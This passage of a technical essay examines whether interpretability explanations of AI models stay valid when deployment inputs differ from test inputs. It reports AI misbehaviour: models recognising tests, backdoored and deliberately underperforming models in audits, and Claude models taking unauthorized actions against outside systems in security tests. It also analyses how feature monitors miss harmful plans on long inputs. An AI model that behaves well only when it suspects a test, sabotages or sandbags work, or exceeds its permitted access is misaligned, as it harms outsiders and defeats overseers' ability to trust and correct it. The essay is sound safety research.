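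The map remained a good account of what the random-walk model had learned, but it couldn't predict the model's errors. Beckmann and colleagues sort 93.5% of the illegal turns into four kinds of failure, which explains fairly briefly why they happen. Predicting a particular illegal turn is harder because it requires reading the activations to see which wrong intersections have become active. It is still unknown whether a short description could predict such a turn without running the network.

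In the other two models, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections to the same standard, so the map was probably never a good explanation of those models. This wasn't apparent on ordinary trips, where their routes were valid. Neither study looked for a short description of what these two models do after a detour, so they are better candidates for opaque behavior than the random-walk model.

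### Pixels needed to fix a decision

For image classifiers, an early study measured the size of explanations directly, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a method called VERIX+ that explains one decision at a time. It divides an image $x$ into a set of pixels $A$, which is the explanation, and the remaining pixels $B$. The decision must stay the same if the pixels in $A$ keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$:

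$$x'_A = x_A \ \text{ and } \ |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i \in B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x') = f(x).$$

VERIX+ starts with the pixels that seem least important and uses a verification tool to check whether it can move them into $B$. The tool has to rule out every permitted change, not just a sample. When the process finishes, no pixel in $A$ can be removed without losing the guarantee. A different set might be smaller, since VERIX+ doesn't search for the smallest one, which would take far too long.

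Wu and colleagues applied this to MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and set $\varepsilon$ to 5%. They also tested adversarial digits, which are altered to mislead the network, and a second network trained to resist such attacks. The table shows the average number of pixels in an explanation.

| Digits | Network's answer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
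| Ordinary | Right | 177 | 128 |
| Ordinary | Wrong | 399 | 311 |
| Adversarial | Right | 466 | 299 |
| Adversarial | Wrong | 562 | 536 |

The averages leave out images for which no permitted change could affect the network's decision, each of which would count as zero pixels. These images made up 4% of the correctly classified ordinary digits for the ordinary network and 52% for the adversarially trained one.

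In another MNIST network, explanations were also larger for images that weren't digits at all. Explanation size separated digits from photographs of objects and animals with an AUROC of 93%, and from traffic signs with an AUROC of 98%. The network's confidence separated them less well in both cases.

These results show that single decisions depend on more pixels when the input is unusual, but not that the network's rule is longer for those inputs. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the average brightness of a 784-pixel image is above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that any pixel can change by up to 0.05 in either direction. If the average is 0.52, at most 313 pixels can vary freely, so the other 471 have to stay fixed to guarantee the answer. Under the same one-line rule, 628 pixels have to stay fixed if the average is 0.51, and none if it is 0.56.

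The opposite can happen too. A network might check whether each of 20 pixels is black or white and look up its answer in a random table. Those 20 pixels determine every decision, but the table has about a million entries, like the table in the two-region example.

VERIX+ therefore measures mainly how close an input is to a different decision, which fits the results well. Adversarial digits are made by searching for small changes that alter the decision, and adversarial training shortens the explanations by making decisions more stable. Finding out whether behavior is harder to describe across a whole region would require a single rule that covers many inputs.

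### Simpler behavior far from the training data

Classifiers often drift toward a constant answer as their inputs become stranger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this on eight datasets with several kinds of network. The constant is close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

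where $y_i$ are the correct training answers and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for an error. For an ordinary classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data.

The researchers traced the drift to shrinking activations. A network's weights mostly respond to the directions in which its training activations lie. Activations from unfamiliar inputs match these directions less well, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the output increasingly depends on constants the network adds regardless of the input.

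A developer can make use of this. In one experiment, a network had to predict the reward for each action, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network that responds the same way to every image does best by abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network abstained more often. For the noisiest images, "it abstains" would be a very short explanation of the network's behavior.

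However, even when a network's outputs drift toward a constant, its final choices may have no short explanation. If a classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of almost exactly 10%, its probabilities are easy to describe, but tiny differences between them determine which class it picks. Those differences might follow no simple pattern. This may be why explanations for the unrelated images in the VERIX+ study needed so many pixels, although nobody has tested that. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs, and only one of their datasets consisted of text.

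Networks that output a number can become simple in another way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that certain ReLU networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. If $v$ is the direction and $t$ is the distance along it, then for any further step $h$,

$$f((t+h)v) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The proof covers extremely wide two-layer networks under idealized training. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output along each direction almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

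But the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction. In two dimensions, a list of 360 slopes, one per degree, might be good enough. In hundreds of dimensions there are far too many directions to list, and the theorem gives no short formula for all the slopes. The behavior is simple along each line from the origin but not necessarily across the whole region. The behavior also depends on the type of unit. *Exactness at Inference* notes that GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, goes to zero on one side and becomes linear on the other. In the measured case, a GELU network's error grew without limit on both sides, although one might expect the network to flatten out on one.

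*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence of simplification in language models. The researchers measured how much of the squared length of a model's final activations lies in the largest 10% of entries. This share rose with harder math problems, more answer choices, longer contexts, and contexts that contradicted what the model had learned. In a small model the researchers trained from scratch, activations for familiar material eventually spread out again, while those for unfamiliar material stayed more concentrated.

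Concentrated activations don't imply a short rule for the answers, just as a small energy loss didn't in Lim and colleagues' work. The effect is also a trend across whole datasets, with noise at the level of individual inputs. Still, the finding shows that unfamiliar inputs don't make every aspect of a model more complicated.

### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have measured explanation length for one language model on both its test inputs and its deployment inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues came closest when they compared circuits for common and rare words. In Pythia-410M, the circuits contained 4.1% of the network's connections for the most common words and 4.9% for rare ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 2.5% and 3.2%. But these differences are small, and the smallest model showed the opposite pattern. In a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, rare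 words didn't consistently need larger circuits.

A direct test could use a model with public weights and one yes-or-no behavior, such as whether a coding agent asks for permission before it deletes a file:

1. Collect 30,000 relevant inputs from the developer's tests and 30,000 from deployment. Record the model's most likely answer to each, and set aside 10,000 from each group for checking.
2. Choose several kinds of explanation, such as written rules, decision trees and circuits, and fix a way to count the bits in each.
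3. Search for the most accurate explanation at a series of lengths. Do this separately for the two groups, with the same amount of computing.
4. Plot the disagreement on the inputs set aside against explanation length.
5. Apply the explanations from the test inputs to the deployment inputs without changing them.

Ten thousand inputs are enough to estimate a 1% disagreement rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Step 5 shows whether the old explanation still works. If it doesn't, the plots from step 4 show whether it is merely outdated.

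The experiment should cover a range of tolerances, because the choice of target score can change the result. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) looks for the smallest circuit that scores above 0.85, and the size of that circuit is a practical stand-in for explanation length at one tolerance. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Their circuits were the same size at a target of 85%, but at 95% the ordinary model needed 16,000 connections and the adversarially trained one needed 2,000.

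The mix of answers also affects how long an explanation must be. If the agent asks for permission on 99% of test inputs and 60% of deployment inputs, "it always asks" is good enough for the test inputs at a tolerance of 1%, but the deployment inputs need a longer explanation. The cause might be that users give the agent riskier tasks, not that the tasks are unfamiliar. Researchers could check this by comparing subsets with the same mix of answers and by sorting the deployment inputs by how much they resemble the training data.

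The number of inputs limits what the experiment can measure. A list of the 20,000 answers used in the search takes at most 20,000 bits, but it doesn't help predict the answer for any new input. If the behavior came from a table with a million entries, longer explanations would fit the search inputs better without fitting new inputs any better. The disagreement rate on new inputs would not fall, and researchers couldn't convert it into an explanation length.

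They would also have to rule out that their search had missed a short explanation. To estimate how often that happens, they could train copies of the model to behave in known ways on certain inputs. Some copies would follow a new short rule, and others a random lookup table. If the search found nearly all the planted rules, but no explanation of any kind worked on the deployment inputs, that would be strong evidence of an opaque region. It wouldn't be proof, because the planted rules might be easier to find than the ones a model learns by itself.

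The amount of computation looks manageable for small models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 hours of GPU time to extract their 75 circuits from models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Real deployment inputs may be harder to get, because the companies that run the models usually hold this data, which includes private conversations.

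## Where does a safety case based on interpretability depend on the inputs?

A safety case based on interpretability depends on the inputs at nearly every step, including the last one, where the developer concludes that a model is safe because certain features haven't fired. Anthropic sketched such a case in 2024, but its risk reports since then rely mostly on behavioral tests, monitoring and limits to what the models can do. A failed explanation would weaken those reports only slightly, although a change in inputs can weaken their other evidence too.

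### Anthropic's sketch

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlines how a company could argue that a highly capable model won't commit sabotage. ASL-4 was a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could, for example, do AI research on their own. Such a model might deliberately undermine its developer's tests or monitoring, so good test results alone aren't convincing. The sketches are hypothetical, and Grosse acknowledges that none fully deals with sabotage.

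The sketch that uses interpretability has roughly four steps:

1. Train a feature dictionary on the model's activations, with sparse autoencoders or a similar method.
2. Identify features of high concern, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Researchers can label features from the texts that activate them, or see which ones fire when they instruct or perturb the model to be misaligned.
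3. Monitor these features in deployment. If they fire more than a handful of times, withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
4. Check the method on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

If the features stay quiet, the developer argues that the model hasn't been planning sabotage.

The monitoring in step 3 runs on the deployment inputs, which is an advantage over a test that ends before release. But everything the developer knows about what the features mean comes from other inputs.

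### Features that almost never fire

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find features of high concern. These features must almost never fire on harmless inputs, or the rule in step 3 would force the developer to withdraw a safe model. But a dictionary generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and automatic labeling needs examples of texts that activate a feature. Developers therefore can't find these features using ordinary deployment data.

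Goldowsky-Dill listed several places to look instead. Each needs something to carry over to the deployed model and its inputs.

| Where to look | What has to carry over |
|---|---|
| The model before safety training | The features have to survive a change in the weights |
| Transcripts of harmful behavior that the model didn't write | The model has to use the same features when it makes such plans itself |
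| Prompts that tell the model to behave badly | Obeying an instruction has to look the same inside the model as acting on its own |
| Activations that researchers have perturbed | A dictionary learned on the altered model has to fit the unaltered one |

Another problem with prompting a model to take catastrophic actions is that developers want it to refuse. If safety training works, these prompts won't produce examples of catastrophic actions, which are the most important ones.

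Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to show that the features likely carry over, but that high confidence would be difficult to reach. Anthropic agreed in its reply that finding the features was an open problem and might be impossible. It called his suggestions plausible and added that a circuit or a combination of features might work if no single feature was a clear enough sign of harmful intent.

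The objection seems right for single features. The search by Heindrich and colleagues missed good features that the dictionary contained, which strengthens the objection.

### Labels and thresholds

In its reply, Anthropic suggested an example of a combined rule, which would raise an alarm when the feature for harmful intent fires and the features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character don't. The model could then write a thriller without setting off the alarm. But the exemption adds a second label that has to stay correct on new inputs.

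Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. A monitoring rule that exempted plans the model attributes to a simulation might have ignored these attacks even if all the labels were correct, though nobody has tested this.

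Features of medium concern are harmful only in some contexts. For example, a model may reasonably lie when it plays a dishonest car salesman. Developers can learn a deception feature from many such harmless examples and hope that it also activates when the model vouches for code that contains a hidden backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill considered this easier than finding features of high concern, but still wanted researchers to test whether the feature activates in harmful cases too.

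The alarm threshold also depends on the inputs. Suppose "a handful" means five alarms and the model handles a billion conversations. The false alarm rate then has to stay below five in a billion. If the developer tests a million harmless conversations and gets no alarm, the rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence, which still allows 3,000 false alarms in a billion conversations. That limit holds only for the mix of conversations in the test. A new product for crime novelists could bring in many more harmless texts about harmful plans. The developer could raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more real plans.

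### Deliberately misaligned models

Step 4 can reveal such misses, but only the kinds that the misaligned models produce. Goldowsky-Dill thought it feasible to use poisoned training data to build models that misbehave in response to a trigger. Realistic models that scheme against their developers would be harder to build. A developer could also wait to catch and study the first real schemer, which he called a risky game. In its reply, Anthropic did not specify where the misaligned models would come from.

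Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, which mainly concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6, describes several exercises of this kind. They tested audits that combine different methods, so they don't measure what interpretability can do alone:

- Human investigators found the problem in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to be subtly misaligned.
- An automated audit caught seven of ten odd behaviors that researchers had induced in Claude Sonnet 3.5 through its instructions. One of the three it missed was a way of quietly underperforming on research, which looks much like ordinary weakness.
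- The same kind of audit rated four misaligned variants of Claude Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than the corresponding normal models.
- A person working with an automated auditor identified three saboteurs based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't flag two harmless models. The saboteurs had no explicit training in hiding what they did.

These are good results, but all the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and researchers tried hard to make the misalignment difficult to find only in the first exercise. Anthropic expects narrowly targeted behavior, such as a backdoor from poisoned data, to be especially difficult to catch. An audit that passes all four exercises could still miss a model that misbehaves only on a kind of input that none of the exercises included.

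### When no feature fires

If a feature meant to detect harmful plans stays inactive, that is evidence that the model has none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the feature misses real plans. If the model forms $n$ harmful plans and the feature misses each independently with probability $m$, the probability that it misses all of them is $m^n$.

The Gemini probes show how much $m$ can change with the inputs. The simplest probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones. If a feature for harmful intent had the same miss rates and the model formed ten harmful plans, the probability of no alarm would be about two in a billion in short sessions and 91% in long ones. If the developer saw no alarms, that would therefore be excellent evidence of safety in short sessions but almost no evidence in long ones.

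The Gemini probes were meant to detect harmful requests by users, so the miss rates for a model's own intentions could be quite different. Misses also probably aren't independent, since similar plans in similar sessions may all go undetected for the same reason. Ten plans may therefore give the feature little more than one independent chance to fire, which makes the absence of a detection even less informative.

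### Ward and Habli's pattern

Safety engineers have also considered what an argument from interpretability needs. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, propose a reusable structure for arguing that a system is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The argument has to show three things:

- The method gives the right kind of explanation and is faithful enough in the given context.
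- People receive the explanation at the right time and in the right setting, and they are the right audience.
- The format is one that this audience can understand.

One example is a system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second network uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians also identify the tissues before they make a diagnosis, so they can follow the system's logic even though nobody has explained either network.

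Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, because the system works in these two steps. It does so on every possible scan, so no change in inputs can make that part of the explanation out of date. But the explanation covers much less than a circuit would. Clinicians can't learn from it how the second network gets from the map to the diagnosis, and that process could change on unfamiliar scans.

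Clinicians can also check the map against the scan each time, so they might notice if a new type of scanner caused the first network to produce a wrong map. In Anthropic's sketch, by contrast, nobody would have a reason to investigate if a feature failed to activate when it should.

Ward and Habli's pattern requires faithfulness in a given context, but it defines context by time, setting and audience, not by inputs. A hospital could satisfy all three criteria and then start treating patients with different diseases. Adding the range of inputs to the definition would help, especially since Ward and Habli warn that several quite different explanations can be equally faithful to a model, and those explanations may diverge on new inputs.

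### The role of interpretability in published risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the work of people who use them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Its summary bases this conclusion on Claude Opus 4's capabilities, its behavior and the safeguards around it, and doesn't mention interpretability. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months and covered nine pathways to catastrophic harm.

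Anthropic's February 2026 report is more explicit about interpretability. It makes four claims about Opus 4.6:

1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
2. An assessment of the model found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason covertly and carry out long plans makes ambitious sabotage very difficult under the existing safeguards.

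Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation for the assessment. Anthropic thinks this would probably have revealed misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but doesn't think it would have caught misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied. Anthropic also acknowledges that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment, and compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people.

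If every interpretability result in the report were wrong, the case would lose some support for the second and third claims. It would still have the simulated scenarios, the experience with earlier models, the monitoring and the limits on capability. The 2024 sketch would lose almost all of its support.

The rest of the evidence also depends on inputs. Anthropic writes that its case against misalignment in particular contexts "depends more on the precise distribution of scenarios we test". Vending-Bench 2, a test that wasn't meant to measure alignment, revealed mildly concerning behavior that the main assessment hadn't led Anthropic to expect.

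The argument that a model isn't reasoning covertly also depends on the inputs. Models such as Opus 4.6 can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers replaced this text with a paraphrase and found that the model solved math problems just as well, so it apparently wasn't hiding useful information in the wording. The experiment covered only math, but Anthropic expects the result to apply more broadly because math is one of the domains where hidden reasoning should help most. That is reasonable, but it is still an inference from one kind of input to others.

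Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. None of its eight main claims about misalignment is specifically about interpretability. It lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because incidents in security tests had increased its uncertainty, not because an explanation of the models' internals had failed.

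METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

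A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities doesn't rely on circuits or feature labels, but it weakens as models improve, as Buhl and colleagues expected. In February, none of 16 Anthropic employees surveyed thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Anthropic still said that its case for ruling out that level of autonomy was weaker than for any earlier model.

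OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on these guidelines, lists alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring as their three technical parts. As the report describes them, none requires an explanation of the model's internal computation. Under the guidelines, developers should, however, track whether models recognize tests and change their behavior.

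### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell tests from real use may behave well in every test and badly in deployment. Take an equal number of test inputs and deployment inputs, and let $a$ be the highest accuracy with which the model could sort them. If $r_{\text{test}}$ and $r_{\text{deploy}}$ are its rates of misbehavior on the two groups, then

$$|r_{\text{deploy}} - r_{\text{test}}| \le 2a - 1.$$

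This is because misbehavior can serve as a guess about whether the model is deployed. Someone who guessed "deployment" whenever the model misbehaved, and "test" otherwise, would be right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{\text{deploy}} - r_{\text{test}})$, which can't exceed $a$. If the model can only guess at random, $a$ is 50% and the two rates of misbehavior must be equal. At 60%, they can differ by up to 20 percentage points. At 95%, they can differ by up to 90, so a model that never misbehaved in tests could still misbehave up to 90% of the time in deployment.

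The inequality only gives a limit, since a model might recognize every test and still behave the same. A similar limit applies to explanations, where $a$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier. If $a$ is 95%, an explanation that is wrong on 1% of test inputs could be wrong on as many as 91% of deployment inputs.

For most shifts in inputs, a developer can collect examples of the new inputs and add them to the tests. For example, if users start to give a model longer tasks, the developer can test the model on longer tasks. This works less well when the model recognizes something artificial about the tests, because new tests may have the same flaw.

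In February, Anthropic called test recognition the biggest challenge for its assessments. Opus 4.6 explicitly reasoned about being tested or trained about as often as its predecessor did. This moderately affected its behavior, mainly its willingness to help with misuse. According to an analysis of model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of behavioral test transcripts. For its successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of test awareness that the model doesn't always express.

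Interpretability is especially useful here because it can reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. *Section 4b*, a set of unofficial notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated search for features that represent deception, test awareness and other concepts. Anthropic then monitored these features in samples of the model's training transcripts. This resembles the 2024 sketch but uses training data, so a deception feature that stays inactive there is equally uncertain evidence about deployment.

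Anthropic also tries to suppress test awareness. For Opus 4.6, it altered the model's activations to inhibit features that might lead the model to classify its input as a test, and ran most of its important tests both with and without this change. If the behavior stays the same, that is some reassurance. But the method works only if researchers have found the right features for those tests. The altered activations may also differ from any that occur in deployment.

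The best evidence against widespread faking is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, whose behavior didn't change in major, safety-relevant ways between testing and deployment. If its training tended to produce models that behave well only in tests, Anthropic would expect to have seen a difference by now. It relies on monitoring and user reports to detect such differences, so it could have missed some harm. Anthropic grants that the argument can't rule out a model that consistently avoids detection.

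An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows that good behavior can be hard to interpret. The institute gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer Claude models behaved better in follow-up tests, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

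Whether training or test awareness explains the behavior matters a great deal for a safety case. If training does, "the model doesn't attack outsiders" may be a good description in deployment too, but if test awareness does, the description may hold only where the model suspects a test.

### Making understanding part of the decision

Even a careful safety case can fail if the people who approve a deployment don't know where the case's explanations stop working. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers now write safety cases quickly and partly with AI, so a coherent one no longer proves that anyone understands the system. They propose that decision-makers document and defend their understanding of the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and how they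 framed that decision.

One part of the method deals with "felicitous falsehoods", which are simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. Most explanations of neural networks are of this kind. "The model reports its actions honestly" might be true enough for a customer service chatbot but not for an agent that works unsupervised for a day. The method requires evidence that each simplification is good enough, and reviewing that evidence is an obvious time to ask about the inputs.

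Decision-makers also write a statement of their own understanding, backed by evidence that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They have to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. For a safety case based on interpretability, a reviewer could ask them to predict what would happen to the feature labels if sessions became ten times as long. Someone who had only read the summary would probably struggle to answer.

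Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could produce the required descriptions in both cases, and in the robotics case doing so led them to change the safety argument. They designed tests of decision-makers' understanding but haven't tried them on anyone, so we don't know yet whether the method improves decisions.

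They also found that companies building on a general-purpose model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which AI developers don't provide. The robotics company knows what tasks it will give the agent, while the developer knows which inputs it used to check its explanations. Without a shared document listing those inputs, neither can tell whether the explanations cover the robotics company's tasks.

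## How should a safety case state the inputs for which an explanation holds?

A safety case should describe the tested inputs precisely enough for someone else to draw a fresh sample of them, and it should state a limit on how often the explanation may fail on that sample. A developer can use the description and the limit to calculate how far to trust the explanation after a given shift in inputs. This calculation covers ordinary changes in use, but it fails when attackers choose the inputs, so the safety case needs a different kind of claim for attacks.

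### The parts of a claim

Suppose a safety case for a coding agent contains the sentence "We understand when the agent asks for permission before it deletes a file." Nobody could refute this, because it leaves open which version of the agent and which sessions it covers, and how many exceptions would make it false. A version that people can check has seven parts:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The weights released on March 1, with the developer's standard instructions |
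| Behavior | Whether the agent asks the user before it deletes a file |
| Explanation | "It asks unless it created the file itself in the same session" |
| Inputs | All points in February's sessions where the next step was to delete a file, in sessions of up to two hours with the standard tools |
| Tolerance | The rule and the agent disagree in at most 0.1% of cases |
| Confidence | 95%, from 3,000 cases drawn at random, with no disagreement |
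| End of validity | New weights, instructions or tools; a kind of case that becomes more than 20 times as common; more than 1% of cases outside the tested range |

Most of these entries belong to what Buhl and colleagues call the scope of a safety case, but each table here covers only one explanation, so a single safety case might need dozens of them.

Because an older version of the agent produced February's sessions, the developer gives the new version each session up to the relevant point and records what it does next. The standard instructions appear next to the weights because they are part of every input. If the developer rewrites them, every input in deployment differs at least slightly from the tested ones. Rerunning the 3,000 cases is probably easier than arguing that the new wording makes no difference.

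The developer also has to define what counts as disagreement. An agent chooses its words partly at random, so it may ask for permission in one run and not in the next. In this example, the rule has to match what the agent did in a single run. For a circuit, the claim would also have to name the replacement values used in the ablation test, since Miller and colleagues found that such choices can change the result.

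Finally, the cases have to be independent. If the 3,000 deletions came from only 30 sessions, they would be much weaker evidence, because an agent that follows the rule once in a session will probably follow it again.

### Two bounds on disagreement after a shift

Let $P$ be the tested input distribution, $Q$ the one in deployment, and $A$ the set of inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the shares that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs:

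$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_B |Q(B) - P(B)|.$$

Since $A$ is one of these sets, its share can't grow by more than this distance:

$$d_Q \le d_P + \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

The distance equals the term $2a - 1$ in the earlier inequality for models that recognize tests, where $a$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier. If only the share of each kind of input changes, the distance is the sum of the increases.

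The other bound treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately. Divide the tested range into kinds of input, and let $d_k$ be the disagreement rate within kind $k$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the overall rate on the tested distribution, $r$ the largest factor by which any tested kind became more common, and $u$ the share of deployment inputs outside the tested range. Then

$$d_Q \;\le\; \sum_k Q(k)\,d_k + u \;\le\; r\sum_k P(k)\,d_k + u \;=\; r\varepsilon + u.$$

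The first step counts every input outside the tested range as a disagreement. The second uses the fact that no kind of input became more than $r$ times as common.

This derivation assumes that the rate within each kind stays the same, so the kinds have to be fairly narrow. If "sessions over 30 minutes" is a single kind and its typical session grows from 40 minutes to two hours, the factor $r$ won't reflect that change.

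Both bounds can be loose. In the earlier example, where long sessions became 20 times as common, an explanation failed on 1% of short chats and 30% of long sessions. Long sessions grew from 2% to 40% of inputs, so the disagreement rate rose from 1.58% to 12.6%. The first bound gives 1.58% + 38%, or about 40%, because it allows for a disagreement in every additional long session. The second gives 20 × 1.58%, or about 32%, because all the tested disagreements might have been in long sessions.

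### A worked example

A developer doesn't know the true rate $\varepsilon$, only the test results. The probability that 3,000 random cases contain no disagreement is $(1-\varepsilon)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. A single disagreement among the 3,000 cases would have raised the limit to about 0.16%.

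With $r = 20$ and $u = 1\%$, the most that the claim about file deletions permits, the bound is

$$20 \times 0.1\% + 1\% = 3\%.$$

In a million decisions, up to 30,000 could break the rule. Up to 20,000 of these would come from tested kinds of case that may have become more common, and up to 10,000 from cases outside the tested range. So a claim with a tolerance of 0.1% on the tests guarantees only that at most 3% of decisions in deployment will break the rule. If the safety case needs a limit of 1%, the developer could tighten the conditions to $r = 5$ and $u = 0.5\%$.

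Both bounds are valid, so the developer can use the smaller one, and which one is smaller depends on the shift. If one kind of case grows from 1% to 20% of cases and another 1% of cases are new, the total variation distance is 20%. The first bound is then about 20%, and the second is 3%. But if one kind grows from one case in a million to one in a thousand, $r$ is 1,000 and the second bound reaches 100%, while the first is about 0.2%.

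With 30,000 clean random tests, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.01% and the second bound to 1.2%. The developer could instead test 3,000 cases of each of ten kinds. To be 95% confident in all ten limits at once, it needs 99.5% confidence in each, which gives a limit of about 0.18% per kind. Adding the 1% of cases outside the tested range again gives a bound of about 1.2%, but this bound holds for any value of $r$.

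Separate tests also let a developer recalculate the overall rate for a new mix of inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, for which the supplier has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true figure is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the accuracy for each animal by its share in Germany.

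### Unexplained decisions and harmful ones

The 3% in the worked example is a limit on how often the rule is wrong, not on how often the agent does harm. If the agent asks about a file it created itself, that counts as a disagreement with the rule, but it delays the user by only a few seconds. Similarly, the simplified models in Friedman and colleagues' study failed on unfamiliar bracket patterns that the original network nearly always got right.

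A decision can also follow the rule and still be harmful. According to the rule, the agent doesn't ask before it deletes a file it created earlier in the session. If the user has since put two hours of work into that file, the explanation correctly predicts that the agent won't ask before deleting it, but the user could lose that work. A safety case therefore needs a separate argument that the explained behavior is acceptable.

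An average rate is also weak evidence about rare, severe cases. Suppose one deletion in a million destroys a company's only backup. The chance that 3,000 random tests include such a case is about 0.3%. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, the developer would need to run about three million random tests and find no such case.

Targeted tests require far fewer cases. If one deletion in a thousand involves a backup, 3,000 tests of such deletions without a failure limit their failure rate to about 0.1%, or about one failure per million deletions overall. This result depends on how closely the test cases resemble real backups. Still, a safety case should list such deletions as a separate entry, with a stricter tolerance and their own sample.

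### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker can make a rare disagreement common. If the rule fails on one input in a million, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but someone who finds that input can send it every time. In the attacker's traffic, $r$ is a million and the disagreement rate is 100%, so the bounds still hold but no longer exclude any disagreement rate. Certified Circuits doesn't solve this problem, since its guarantee concerns edits to the dataset used to find a circuit.

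The alternative is to limit the worst case over a stated set of inputs. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that people already consider safe. They look for the largest difference between the two:

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x)),$$

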